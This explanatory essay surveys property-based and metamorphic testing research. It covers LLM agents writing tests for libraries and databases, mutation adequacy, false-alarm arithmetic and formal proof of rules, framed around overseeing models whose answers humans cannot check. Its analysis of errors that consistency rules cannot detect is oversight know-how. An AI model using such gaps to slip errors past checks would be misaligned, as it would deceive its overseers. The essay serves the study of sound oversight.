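Some properties looked well supported but were wrong. In the web library requests, a class called LookupDict is based on Python's built-in dictionary. From this and the class's name, the agent assumed that LookupDict should behave like a dictionary, and it reported a bug when it did not. A user had raised the same issue in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class was not meant to work like a dictionary.

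The other case concerned a function in the dateutil library that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested the rule that Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found that the function returned other days for the Julian calendar, which some churches still use. In 2025, Easter in those churches fell on Sunday 7 April in the Julian calendar, which is 20 April in the modern one. Software that reads "7 April 2025" as a modern date gets a Monday. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed that it was confusing.

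The rule that Easter falls on a Sunday is true, but the agent misunderstood what the output meant. An expert on Easter could have made the same mistake. In both cases the question could be settled because the people who decided how the software should behave were available to answer it.

### Ten programs in five domains

Python libraries are a convenient place to start because tests can call them directly and they are often well documented. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried the same agent on ten programs: two deep learning libraries (JAX and PyTorch), two databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB), two pieces of system software (OpenSSH, for remote login, and cronie, which runs jobs at set times), two compilers (GCC and Clang), and two engines that run language models for users (vLLM and SGLang).

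Databases, compilers and system software are harder to test because their inputs are queries, programs or configuration files, and random text is almost never valid. For each domain, Naziri and colleagues spent about 30 minutes, with a language model's help, writing a small piece of code that runs the program and returns its output. They changed only 32 of the 290 lines in the agent's prompt. The model, usually Claude Opus 5, supplied all the properties, input generators and checks, working on one documented feature at a time, such as a single database function.

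The researchers had another Claude model label the source of the property in each of 500 sampled tests, and a Google model independently labelled 100 of them. The two models agreed on 75% of those 100. Overall, 78% of the properties came from documentation, either manuals or descriptions within the code, and 14% came from the code itself. The labelling model found no written source for about 4%. Engines for language models were the exception, with only 56% of properties coming from documentation and 38% from code.

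So the agent mostly turned existing descriptions into tests, as MeMo did, but without MeMo's limits on wording or on the kind of relation. The tests used several kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A condition on one output | 54% | The job times that cronie lists match those the test calculates |
| A relation between two runs | 21% | Two ways of writing a weekly schedule give the same job times |
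| Agreement with another implementation | 19% | A PyTorch function gives the same result as NumPy |
| A round trip | 4% | An operation followed by its inverse returns the original value |
| No crash | 2% | The program accepts a valid input |

Checks on a single output are the most common, and some of them require an overseer who can work out the right answer. In one such check, the agent wrote a 92-line program that calculates when a job should run according to cronie's manual, and compared its results with cronie's. The agent found that a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also appeared at midnight on a Monday.

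A PostgreSQL test did not depend on knowing the answer in the same way, because it compared two database functions. One returns the nth value in a range of rows, and the other returns all the values in that range as a list, so the first result should equal the nth item in the list. For one query, the list began with a value, but the function that should have returned that value returned nothing, so one of the two results had to be wrong.

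Tests of the engines that run language models also compared one run with another. For example, a response should not depend on what other users are asking at the same time, or on whether the engine sends it all at once or a few words at a time.

### False alarms and confirmed bugs

Most failures were false alarms, even though the agent had already revised its tests. In the first experiment, which covered 30 features of each program, the agent's tests produced 627 distinct failures. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 and found that 9 were genuine. A simpler tool, Proptest-AI, gives a model the documentation and asks for tests but never runs them. Its tests produced 1,298 distinct failures, and 4 of the 30 they examined were genuine. The samples are too small to show that a larger share of the agent's failures were genuine. Some tests raised false alarms because they expected a particular behaviour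 where the documentation did not specify one.

The researchers then ran a larger search for bugs, covering 742 features. A language model discarded the failures it judged to be false, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. They filed 180 reports:

| Domain | Features tested | Reports | Confirmed, new | Confirmed, duplicate | Rejected | Awaiting a decision |
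|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 180 | 50 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Engines for language models | 153 | 66 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| Databases | 240 | 32 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| System software | 77 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compilers | 92 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 742 | 180 | 65 | 44 | 3 | 68 |

The 44 duplicates are real bugs but not new discoveries, because other people had also reported them. Those reports came after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have reproduced them from that data. Of the other 136 reports, developers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3. They had fixed 23 of the confirmed bugs.

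Developers rejected very few reports, but this reflects the filtering more than the agent's rules, because a second model and a human had checked each report before developers saw it. The humans could do this because they could read the manual and reproduce the failure. They did not check the failures that the second model discarded, so nobody knows how many of those were real bugs.

The differences between domains are hard to interpret. The low figure for databases partly reflects slow replies, since 8 of the 9 PostgreSQL reports were still waiting for a decision. System software had the most new bugs per feature, but 13 of its 14 new bugs were in cronie.

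Some documented properties are difficult to test because the program's output doesn't show enough of what it did. The cronie manual, for example, explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie's output doesn't show how it read a line, so the agent had to devise an indirect test. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote a file with exactly 1,000 and added the line it wanted to test. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting.

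Revising a test can also hide a bug. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges data, the agent found and reported a failure for calls with no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer included such calls, so anyone who kept the test but not the report would have missed the failure.

### Comparison with specialised tools

Compilers and databases already have fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs and mostly look for crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran several for 12 hours each and compared them with the agent's tests. On the two compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% as many code branches as the best fuzzer. This comparison favours the fuzzers, which tested the whole program while the agent covered only 30 features. On PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests reached the most branches.

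The fuzzer MetaMut found 23 compiler crashes, the fuzzer GrayC found 4, and the agent found 4. Neither fuzzer found any of the agent's crashes.

In 156 of the 180 reports, however, the program gave a wrong result instead of crashing, so a tool that looks only for crashes would miss the bug. In ArangoDB, for example, replacing text in an empty string returned a null value instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the day after confirming the bug. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with fuzzers generating the inputs and language models supplying the properties.

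### Tests that copy the code's behaviour

A model that reads both the code and the documentation may treat the code's mistakes as intended. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 methods that use language models to write checks. Of these, 75% included the program under test in the prompt, 30% included a specification, and 20% included documentation.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested how much the code influences a model's judgement. They gave four models a Java method and a check on its output, and asked whether the check was correct. GPT-4o mini accepted 60% of correct checks when the method was also correct, but only 47% when the researchers had planted a fault in the method. The other three models also accepted fewer correct checks when the method was faulty. The models also relied on names.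 When the researchers replaced descriptive names in the tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

Those models are old, but a newer one had a similar problem when it wrote the tests itself. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in code changes to three Python projects and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

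| Project | Tests that reveal the fault | Tests that enforce the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Qiskit | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| pandas | 4.8% | 16.9% |

A test enforces a fault if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing component, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. A programmer who later fixed the fault would see that test fail and might think the fix was wrong. Between 83% and 91% of such tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers studied.

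The procedure was partly responsible. As is normal for tools of this kind, the model had up to six attempts to make its test pass on the code being tested, but a test that exposes a fault in that code cannot pass. Such tools usually discard tests that still fail, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault.

The obvious remedy is to give the model a specification instead of the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes a small experiment on ten real bugs, in which five language models wrote checks from requirements alone. The checks agreed with the requirements more often than with the program.

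A model that writes tests without seeing the code also needs a good specification. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for short Python functions without showing it the code. In one comparison on 30 buggy programs, the tests caught 2 bugs when the model had only a brief request and planned its own tests, 27 when it also had the specification as a paragraph, and all 30 when it had the specification as a list of rules. In the main experiment, tests written from the list never rejected a correct program. Tests written without it rejected 33% of correct programs, even though the prompt told the model to think about unusual inputs.

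The size of this effect depends on the tasks. Haeri and Ghelichi deliberately chose brief requests that left out details, such as how to handle invalid input, and no tester can reliably guess a detail that could reasonably go either way. The specification made no difference on tasks where the request was already clear and the algorithm was the difficult part.

### When the model under test has no specification

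The best results above came from tasks where somebody had written down the correct behaviour. Nobody can write down the correct answers for a model that exceeds human skill. Zheng and colleagues note that even for ordinary language models, developers often describe the behaviour they want only in general terms, such as being helpful or unbiased. The manual for vLLM can support a rule that two users who send the same prompt should get the same response, but not a rule about whether the response is true.

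Sometimes a task description, such as the rules of chess or the wording of a forecasting question, can take the place of documentation, and sometimes theory can. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that the validity of relations is usually uncertain because they are guesses or patterns found in data, but that optimisation theory provides an unlimited supply of provably valid ones. For instance, adding a restriction to a delivery plan can never lower the minimum cost.

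Many questions, such as whether a research plan is likely to succeed, have neither a precise definition nor a theory of this kind. A language model can still propose rules for them, but only from its own knowledge. Relying on a model's knowledge in this way is already common in software testing. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models judged programs or wrote the checks, and asked what could be cited to defend a verdict. In 35 studies it was mainly a specification, in 17 the code or its existing tests, and in 17 only what the model had learned in training.

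Suppose a language model proposes that a research plan should score higher if it adds a second, independent experiment. This rule is plausible but could fail, because the extra experiment might use up money that the first one needs. If the model under test breaks the rule, an overseer has no manual to check whether the rule is right. The maintainers of requests and dateutil could settle a dispute about their software by explaining what they had intended, but nobody's intentions determine whether a research plan will succeed.

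## Which errors a set of rules cannot detect

Even a valid rule can miss errors. Sometimes the tester has not tried the right inputs, and a better search will help, as the genetic algorithm did with Leela. But some errors satisfy the rule on every input, so no search for violations can find them.

### Errors with the same symmetry as the rule

Let g(x) be the correct answer to a question x and e(x) the model's error, so that the model answers

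f(x) = g(x) + e(x).

Suppose a rule requires the answer to stay the same under some change T, such as rotating a chessboard. The correct answers satisfy g(T(x)) = g(x), so they cancel when the tester subtracts one answer from the other:

f(T(x)) − f(x) = e(T(x)) − e(x).

The model breaks the rule only when its error on the changed question differs from its error on the original. If the two errors are always equal, the rule never detects them, however large they are.

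For example, a chess engine might be perfect except that it overvalues bishops, adding 0.2 to the score of the player with more bishops and subtracting 0.2 from the opponent's. Rotating or reflecting a pawnless board does not change the number of bishops, so the error stays the same. Comparing the scores of the board and its seven rotations and reflections reveals every difference between their errors, but not the amount of error they all share.

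Colour mirroring misses this error too. The rules about forced and recommended moves can detect it only when the move changes which player has more bishops, for instance by capturing one.

The same reasoning applies to rules that are not about symmetry. The negation rule for forecasts does not detect an error if the model overrates an event's probability by as much as it underrates the probability of the event's negation. The forecaster that always answers 50% therefore passes. If the right answers are 15% and 85%, its two errors of 35 points cancel.

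### Faulty sine programs

Sine shows how different rules can close these gaps. Suppose a program returns c × sin(x), where c should be 1. It satisfies the rules

sin(π − x) = sin(x)

sin(−x) = −sin(x)

for every value of c, because multiplying both sides of a true equation by c leaves it true. A program that returns twice the sine passes both, and so does one that returns minus the sine.

Another rule is

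sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1.

For the faulty program, the left side is c², so the rule detects the doubled sine, which gives 4. It misses minus the sine because squaring removes the sign. That error breaks the double-angle rule,

sin(2x) = 2 sin(x) sin(π/2 − x),

where the program's left side contains c and its right side contains c². The two sides agree on every input only if c = c², so c must be 0 or 1. The squares rule excludes 0. Together, these two rules therefore detect every wrong multiple of the sine.

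Adding more rules like the first two would not have helped. The 219 relations that MRI found for the sine function all hold for any multiple of the sine, so a program that returned twice the sine would satisfy them all.

Even the squares and double-angle rules miss some errors. A program that returns sin(5x) satisfies all four equations, because multiplying the angles by 5 preserves the relations between them, apart from full turns. For example, π/2 − x becomes 5π/2 − 5x, which is π/2 − 5x plus one full turn. The standard formula for the sine of a sum also fails to detect this error. A simple inequality does detect it, because the sine should rise as the angle goes from 0 to π/2, but this program returns 1 at π/10 and 0 at π/5.

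| Program returns | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | Squares rule | Double-angle rule | Rises from 0 to π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sin(x) | Holds | Holds | Broken | Broken | Holds |
| −sin(x) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Broken | Broken |
| 0 | Holds | Holds | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| sin(5x) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| cos(x) | Broken | Broken | Holds | Broken | Broken |

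No single rule detects all five faults, but the last rule and either of the two before it together detect them all. The first two rules together detect only the cosine. A tester therefore gains more from a few rules of different kinds than from many similar ones. Liu and colleagues likewise found that diverse sets of relations generally detected more faults.

Liu and colleagues argue that a few relations should be enough, but their argument depends on programmers writing something close to what they intended. A programmer is unlikely to write sin(5x) by accident, for example. Nobody writes a trained model's answers line by line, so the argument gives little idea of which errors the model will make.

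### Differences in power between relations

Relations written for real programs also differ greatly in how many faults they detect. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021), in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, measured this for three programs, using relations from earlier studies. They removed mutants whose output matched the original program's on every source input, so a tester with an oracle would have detected all the remaining mutants.

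| Program | What it does | Relations | Best relation detects | Average | Worst relation detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBMap | Matches fragments of DNA or RNA to a reference genome | 8 | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| IBk | Classifies examples by comparing them with similar ones | 11 | 34% | 13% | 8% |
| LingPipe | Finds biomedical terms in articles | 10 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

BBMap's worst relation increases the fragments' quality scores. A tester who chose only that relation would have missed 97% of the mutants.

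Srinivasan and Kanewala then ordered the relations by first picking the one that detected the most mutants, then the one that detected the most of those remaining, and so on. To check that the order was not specific to one set of faults, they tested it on mutants from a different tool and on different inputs. After three relations for BBMap and two for IBk, the next relation added less than 5%. In random order, reaching that point took all eight relations for BBMap and all eleven for IBk.

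They also tried choosing relations by how much of the program's code each one ran, which requires no planted faults. For BBMap, the first relation chosen this way detected 139% more mutants than a random choice when they counted statements, and 184% more when they counted branches. The first relation chosen by planted faults detected 218% more. For IBk, the improvements were 49% by either measure of code and 187% by planted faults. Planted faults were the better guide, provided they resemble the faults a tester wants to find.

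### Whether mutants resemble real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added a test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the larger set also detected more mutants, which was true of 73% of the faults.

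When the added test did not make the program run any new statements, it detected only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests detected no additional ones. A tester watching the mutation score might barely notice that the tests could now detect a real fault.

Just and colleagues also compared thousands of automatically generated sets of tests. For 182 of 194 faults, the sets that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than the sets that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. Mutation scores were therefore a useful indicator of whether tests would detect real faults, and generally a better one than the share of statements that the tests ran.

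The other 27% of the faults (95) had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of a function. They saw no obvious way to imitate the remaining 63. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong, and developers had to modify or rewrite it. In another seven, the program contained code that should not have been there.

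Some of the rest were wrong only in special cases. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 is too large to store and comes out as 0, so the test can give the wrong answer when neither number is zero.

These exceptions matter for oversight because a mutant is usually a small slip in an otherwise correct program, while a model that misjudges a whole class of chess positions has something more like a wrong algorithm.

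Later evidence also supports a limited use of mutation scores. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examines tests written by language models. The correlation between the tests' mutation scores and the share of real bugs they detected was about 0.5 when the researchers averaged the results one way and weak when they combined them another way. The scores were more useful for comparing one model's tests with another's.

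Researchers have also tried to make mutants more realistic. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) measures the share of real bugs for which the tests that expose the bug also detect at least one of the mutants. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the Ochiai coefficient, a measure of how far two sets overlap. If a tests fail on the bug, b fail on the mutant and s fail on both, the coefficient is

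s ÷ √(a × b).

For instance, if four tests fail on the bug, nine fail on the mutant and three fail on both, the score is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9), or 0.5. Both measures require a collection of real bugs that people have already found.

Without such a collection, testers can plant the kinds of faults that experts worry about. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in 12 small scientific programs. One kind broke a conservation law, as when a simulation of a closed system gradually loses energy. Only about 5% of the planted faults matched any of 1,250 ordinary mutants, and three of the five kinds did not appear among those mutants.

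Relations aimed at one kind of fault scored an average of 0.275 on that kind and 0.061 on the others, where 1 means detecting every fault. The effect was smaller than the researchers' target, but it again supports using a variety of relations. A set of relations about conservation may do little to detect an error in the order of events. A tool such as GenMorph, which selects relations by the ordinary mutants they detect, could also discard the relations that detect other kinds of fault.

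### When a set of rules is sufficient

Nobody can list every property that a correct program must have, so a tester needs some other way to decide when to stop adding rules. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) set a minimum in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*. The tester first chooses what the inputs must exercise, such as every statement in the program. For each statement, at least one input that reaches it must then be checked with at least k different rules.

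They also measure partial progress. For each statement, let m be the largest number of relations the tester applies to any single input that reaches it. The statement scores m ÷ k, or 1 if m is more than k, and the overall score is the average across statements. If k is 3 and four statements have m values of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the overall score is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.5.

Fu and colleagues tried this on seven programs of 101 to 10,068 lines. Increasing k raised the share of mutants detected, but the gains became small once k reached 2 or 3, depending on how they chose the inputs. They required the k relations to make different kinds of comparison between outputs, which is a strict condition because large collections of relations can be very repetitive. For grep, a program that searches text for patterns, they had 25,168 relations but at most four kinds of comparison.

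The relations also exposed a bug in a widely studied program that splits text into parts. The program treated quoted text as complete even when the closing quotation mark was missing. Researchers had used it in experiments for more than a decade without noticing the bug.

The results level off when k reaches 2 or 3, which is encouraging for testers with limited time. At that point, they approach what the tester would get by using every relation in the collection, but even the full collection may still miss many faults. If none of the relations can detect a fault, increasing k will not help.

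A stricter definition has the same limit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, start with a collection of candidate relations and a list of planted faults. They call a subset complete if it detects every listed fault that the whole collection can detect. They separately report the faults that no candidate detects and do not count them against completeness. For OpenMC, a program that simulates how particles move through matter, they found a complete set of four relations, although there was one planted fault that no candidate detected.

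Finding the smallest complete set of rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. But repeatedly choosing the rule that detects the most remaining faults gives a set at most 1 + ln q times as large as the smallest, where q is the number of faults to detect. For 100 faults, the limit is about 5.6 times. On the sine table, this method finds a set of the smallest possible size, two rules. It first chooses the rule that sine rises from 0 to π/2, which detects four of the five faults, and then one of the two rules that detect the fifth, the doubled sine.

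To save work, a tester might group similar faults and use one from each group. Li, Yang and colleagues proved that this is safe exactly when each fault left out can be detected by every relation that detects some particular fault the tester kept.

The faulty sine programs that return 2 sin(x), −sin(x) and 0 all compute wrong multiples of the sine, so a tester might naturally group them together. If the tester kept only 2 sin(x) to represent the group, they could choose the double-angle rule, which detects that fault but misses the program that always returns 0. The number of groups can therefore be a poor guide to the number of relations needed. In one of the real examples, nine classes of fault required 19 relations.

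### Planting errors in AI models

Researchers can also plant faults to measure how well rules test machine-learning software. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, studied IBk, the classifier in the table above, which labels a new example by finding the most similar examples in its training data. An earlier study had reported that 11 relations detected 19 of 24 planted faults (79%). Saha and Kanewala used the same relations on 709 faults and detected 105 (14.8%). They think the earlier faults were a poor sample of the faults that could occur.

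The 14.8% figure is uncertain, however. In random samples of 100 mutants from each of two tools, the relations detected 43.6% and 35.1%. A random sample should usually give about the same rate as the set it comes from, so these results are hard to reconcile with 14.8%. Both are still well below 79%.

Larger training sets made almost no difference, as one would expect if many of the missed faults satisfy the rules on nearly every input. Several of the rules require predictions to stay the same when the tester reorders the features of the examples, or to change correspondingly when the tester swaps the labels. A classifier that used the least similar example instead of the most similar one would satisfy both kinds of rule, even though its predictions could be very bad. It would also satisfy the rule that removing one class from the training data should not affect predictions of the other classes.

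Saha and Kanewala planted faults in the code that runs the classifier. A neural network can make mistakes even if its code is correct, because what it learned may be wrong. Faults in how developers train the network are closer to this problem. Li, Yang and colleagues mention DeepCrime, a tool that plants such training faults by imitating real faults in deep-learning programs.

An overseer could also add known errors to a model's answers and count how many a set of rules detects, but the count would depend heavily on which errors the overseer chose. Suppose a chess engine gives the same score to all eight rotations and reflections of each pawnless board. If the overseer changes the score of any single board by 0.6, that board will break the rule that these scores must match. If the overseer instead raises the score of every board where the player to move has a bishop, no board will break the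 rule.

The overseer would need examples of the model's real mistakes to find out which kind is more common. Just and colleagues could use 357 real faults because developers had already found and fixed them. People may not know what typical mistakes look like for a model that exceeds human skill, and whoever chooses the planted errors may overlook the same kinds of mistakes as the rule-writer.

Some real mistakes eventually come to light, as when forecasting questions resolve. When Paleka and colleagues compared violations with accuracy, violations of the negation rule predicted accuracy poorly on questions from news articles. A rule that seems good at detecting planted errors could likewise fail to track real ones.

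An overseer could find a chess engine's mistakes by comparing its scores with those of a stronger version, such as Leela with a longer search. Where the scores differ greatly, the weaker version is probably wrong, and the overseer could count how often its scores for those positions also break a rule. This would test the rules on mistakes that nobody had planted, but it would leave out mistakes that both versions make.

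## Telling an invalid rule from a wrong answer

Adding more kinds of rules catches more faults, but each new rule can also raise false alarms. A violation looks the same whether it comes from a wrong answer, an invalid rule or a valid rule that was misapplied. If the model makes many mistakes, a wrong answer is usually the best explanation, but that explanation becomes less likely as the model improves.

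### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an overseer gives a model 100,000 pairs of questions that are meant to be equivalent, and flags every pair that gets two different answers. In 100 pairs, the different answers expose a real error. Another 1,000 pairs are not equivalent, and half of those get different answers that are both correct. The overseer has then flagged 600 pairs, of which 100, or one in six, contain a real error.

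A model that makes a tenth as many errors would produce only 10 real alarms but the same 500 false ones, so about one alarm in fifty would be real. The false alarms would remain because a model that understands two different questions should still answer them differently.

| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 500 | 1 in 6 |
| Model with a tenth of the errors | 10 | 500 | 1 in 51 |
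| Same model, after removing nine in ten of the invalid pairs | 10 | 50 | 1 in 6 |

To keep the share of real alarms constant, the overseer has to remove invalid pairs as fast as the developers remove the model's errors. People could instead review only the alarms, but they would have to be very accurate. If they mistakenly approved 2% of the 500 invalid pairs, 10 false alarms would remain alongside the 10 real ones.

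Database testing shows how severe this effect can be. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Argus, a tool that has a language model write pairs of queries that should always return the same results. Each pair is a template with gaps, which Argus can fill in to make thousands of tests. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the pairs were equivalent, and Argus tested the database DuckDB until it had 20 bug reports, all of which were false alarms.

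When the researchers checked 20 pairs that GPT-5 had accepted, only one was invalid. But finding a single bug in a mature database often takes thousands of queries, while one invalid template can raise many false alarms. In one false alarm, the first query selected every row of a table, and the second selected the rows where a value was greater than or equal to itself or less than itself. These look equivalent, but the second query leaves out any row where the value is missing, because the database treats both comparisons as unknown.

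### Causes of false alarms in language tasks

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that ran the largest experiment on language models, with 36 rules and about 560,000 tests. The paper reports that between 0% and 70% of violations were false alarms, depending on the rule and the task. Earlier studies of language software had reported rates from 0% to 57%.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* gives examples of the main causes:

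| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The change to the input altered its meaning | A misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile |
| The software did not recognise two matching answers | One answer was "unknown" and the other said the same in different words |
| Two different answers were both correct | Charles II was both the "son" and the "successor" of Charles I |

Bad changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms overall. Comparing answers was hardest when the model could answer freely. The comparison caused no false alarms in a task where the model had to choose one of three labels.

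A rule can also be valid for one task and invalid for another. Replacing a word with a synonym can change the tone of a film review, but replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings is harmless. The researchers single out a few rules that produced many violations and few false alarms. One swaps the two people or things in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, and requires the model to reverse the relation. The models broke this rule in 80% of tests.

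LLMorph lets testers attach conditions to a rule so that it can identify tests where the rule does not apply, but someone still has to think of the conditions.

The arithmetic above suggests that false alarms should make up a larger share of a better model's violations. GPT-4 broke the rules in 14% of tests and the weaker Hermes 2 in 21%, yet the share of genuine violations was similar for both. One possible reason is that some false alarms depend on the model. The comparison software has fewer chances to make a mistake when a model words its answers more consistently. Other false alarms come from bad changes to the input, which are bad whichever model is tested.

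The researchers reran each violation nine times, and the results support this distinction. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms from bad input changes appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine violations. For false alarms from errors in comparing answers, the figure was between 0% and 11%, depending on the type. An overseer who kept only the violations that always recurred would therefore remove most comparison errors but keep a larger share of the invalid inputs than of the real mistakes.

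### Looking for a pattern in the violations

If a rule fails only on certain kinds of input, the pattern may show what is wrong with it. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues tried this on a small calculator program in *Bug or not Bug?* (2023). They generated 100 random pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 and recorded which pairs broke each of four rules. One rule was that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result.

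| Operation | When a correct program breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Addition | Both numbers are 0 |
| Multiplication | At least one number is 0 |
| Subtraction | The first number is no larger than the second |

For example, 2 − 5 is −3, but multiplying both numbers by 9 gives 18 − 45, which is −27. An algorithm that searches for conditions that always accompany a violation found the subtraction pattern. The researchers found the zeros by inspecting the results. A tester can then add these exceptions to the rule.

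A pattern in the failures does not by itself show whether the rule or the program is wrong. Suppose a faulty calculator returned 0 for any multiplication involving a number above 50. With 9 as the constant, it would break the rule whenever one of the original numbers was 6 or more, a pattern as regular as the one for zero. The tester has to know some arithmetic to see that zero is an exception to the rule and that a bug causes the other pattern.

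Duque-Torres and colleagues include a step where a person looks for obvious faults, and they present the work only as a proof of concept. They also assume that a rule does not apply to an operation if the rule fails every time. Without the human check, a program that was wrong on every input would go undetected, because the rule would be judged not to apply.

### Checking whether a change preserves meaning

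Since bad changes to the input cause so many false alarms, a tester could check each change before relying on it. Chen and Besenk (2026) did this in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* for small models that each did one task, either judging whether a film review was positive, sorting news stories by topic, or sorting software reports into bugs, requests for improvements and questions.

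The researchers masked each word in turn to find the one that most influenced the model's prediction. They then deleted that word or had a language model remove or weaken it, for instance by changing "boring" to "plain". In other tests, they inserted distracting words. The correct label was supposed to stay the same. One automatic check estimated the probability that each version of the text implied the other, and a second measured whether the new version was much less natural.

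The checks greatly reduced the apparent failure rate. When the researchers deleted the most influential word from film reviews, the model DistilBERT changed its prediction in 17.57% of cases. Only 1.71% of cases had a changed prediction and also passed the checks.

However, many of the changes that the checks rejected were probably valid. The researchers asked people whether each change in a sample from all their methods left the correct label unchanged. People said yes for 179 of the 189 changes that the meaning check had accepted (94.7%), but also for 66 of the 108 it had rejected. The true failure rate could therefore be well above 1.71%.

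Some of the remaining failures could also be false alarms. With the best method, an average of 4.63% of changes passed the checks and altered the prediction. People judged that 5.3% of accepted changes of all kinds altered the correct label. A good model should change its prediction when the correct label changes, so these invalid changes could account for much of the apparent failure rate. Chen and Besenk describe the failures that pass their checks as candidates, not confirmed errors.

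One of the researchers' examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its scores pass both checks, although the second version is plainly less positive. The meaning check required a probability of only 0.08. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at how the number of surviving failures fell as they made the check stricter, without using human judgements.

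Other failures are easy to confirm. When the researchers removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks, the model's prediction changed, although anyone can see that the topic of the story stayed the same.

### Counterexamples and human review

A tester can also try a rule on cases where the correct answers are known. For example, computers have solved chess positions with up to seven pieces, so a tester could check a chess rule against those solutions. One counterexample is enough reason to reject the rule or add an exception. A rule that passes might still fail on positions with more pieces.

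This works only if the answers are trustworthy. GenMorph's filters also searched for counterexamples, but they treated the program's own outputs as correct. Mang and colleagues considered running each pair of queries on several databases and discarding pairs whose results differed. They concluded that this would miss some invalid pairs and could also discard valid ones if all the databases had the same bug.

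People can often review a rule without knowing any of the answers, but they still make mistakes. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand but warn that some may describe different events. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools that detect software defects, which found that many publicly shared code changes meant to preserve what the code did had altered it.

Models can help with this review. In Zheng and colleagues' SVPrompt-MR method, a model checks its own proposed rules against instructions for the domain, and experts then give feedback. On a program for thermal-hydraulic safety design, the method found all 44 rules that experts had identified and 24 more. In another study, several models debated whether rules applied to pieces of augmented-reality code. The debate made their judgements more accurate and less likely to change when the researchers reworded the rules.

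A second model can also review violations, as one did for Naziri and colleagues' testing agent. But the DuckDB experiment shows that a reviewer with 95% accuracy may not be good enough if real errors are very rare.

### Proving that a rule is valid

Argus normally uses a formal prover called SQLSolver instead of GPT-5. The prover accepts a pair of queries only if it can prove that they return the same results for every possible set of data. Mang and colleagues checked 20 pairs that it had accepted, and all were valid. Using the prover, Argus found 41 previously unknown bugs in five databases, and developers confirmed 36 of them.

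The prover also rejects many valid rules. Of 10 pairs it rejected, 8 were equivalent, compared with 5 of 10 for GPT-5. Losing valid rules is acceptable if new ones are cheap to generate, and in one experiment, generating the templates cost about $3.

Proof is especially useful for oversight because it can establish how answers are related when nobody can compute them. One example is the rule that rotating a chessboard with no pawns or castling doesn't change the best result a player can force. Every legal move has exactly one counterpart on the rotated board, and a position is checkmate or stalemate exactly when its rotated counterpart is. Each possible game therefore has a counterpart with the same result, which proves the rule without showing who would win.

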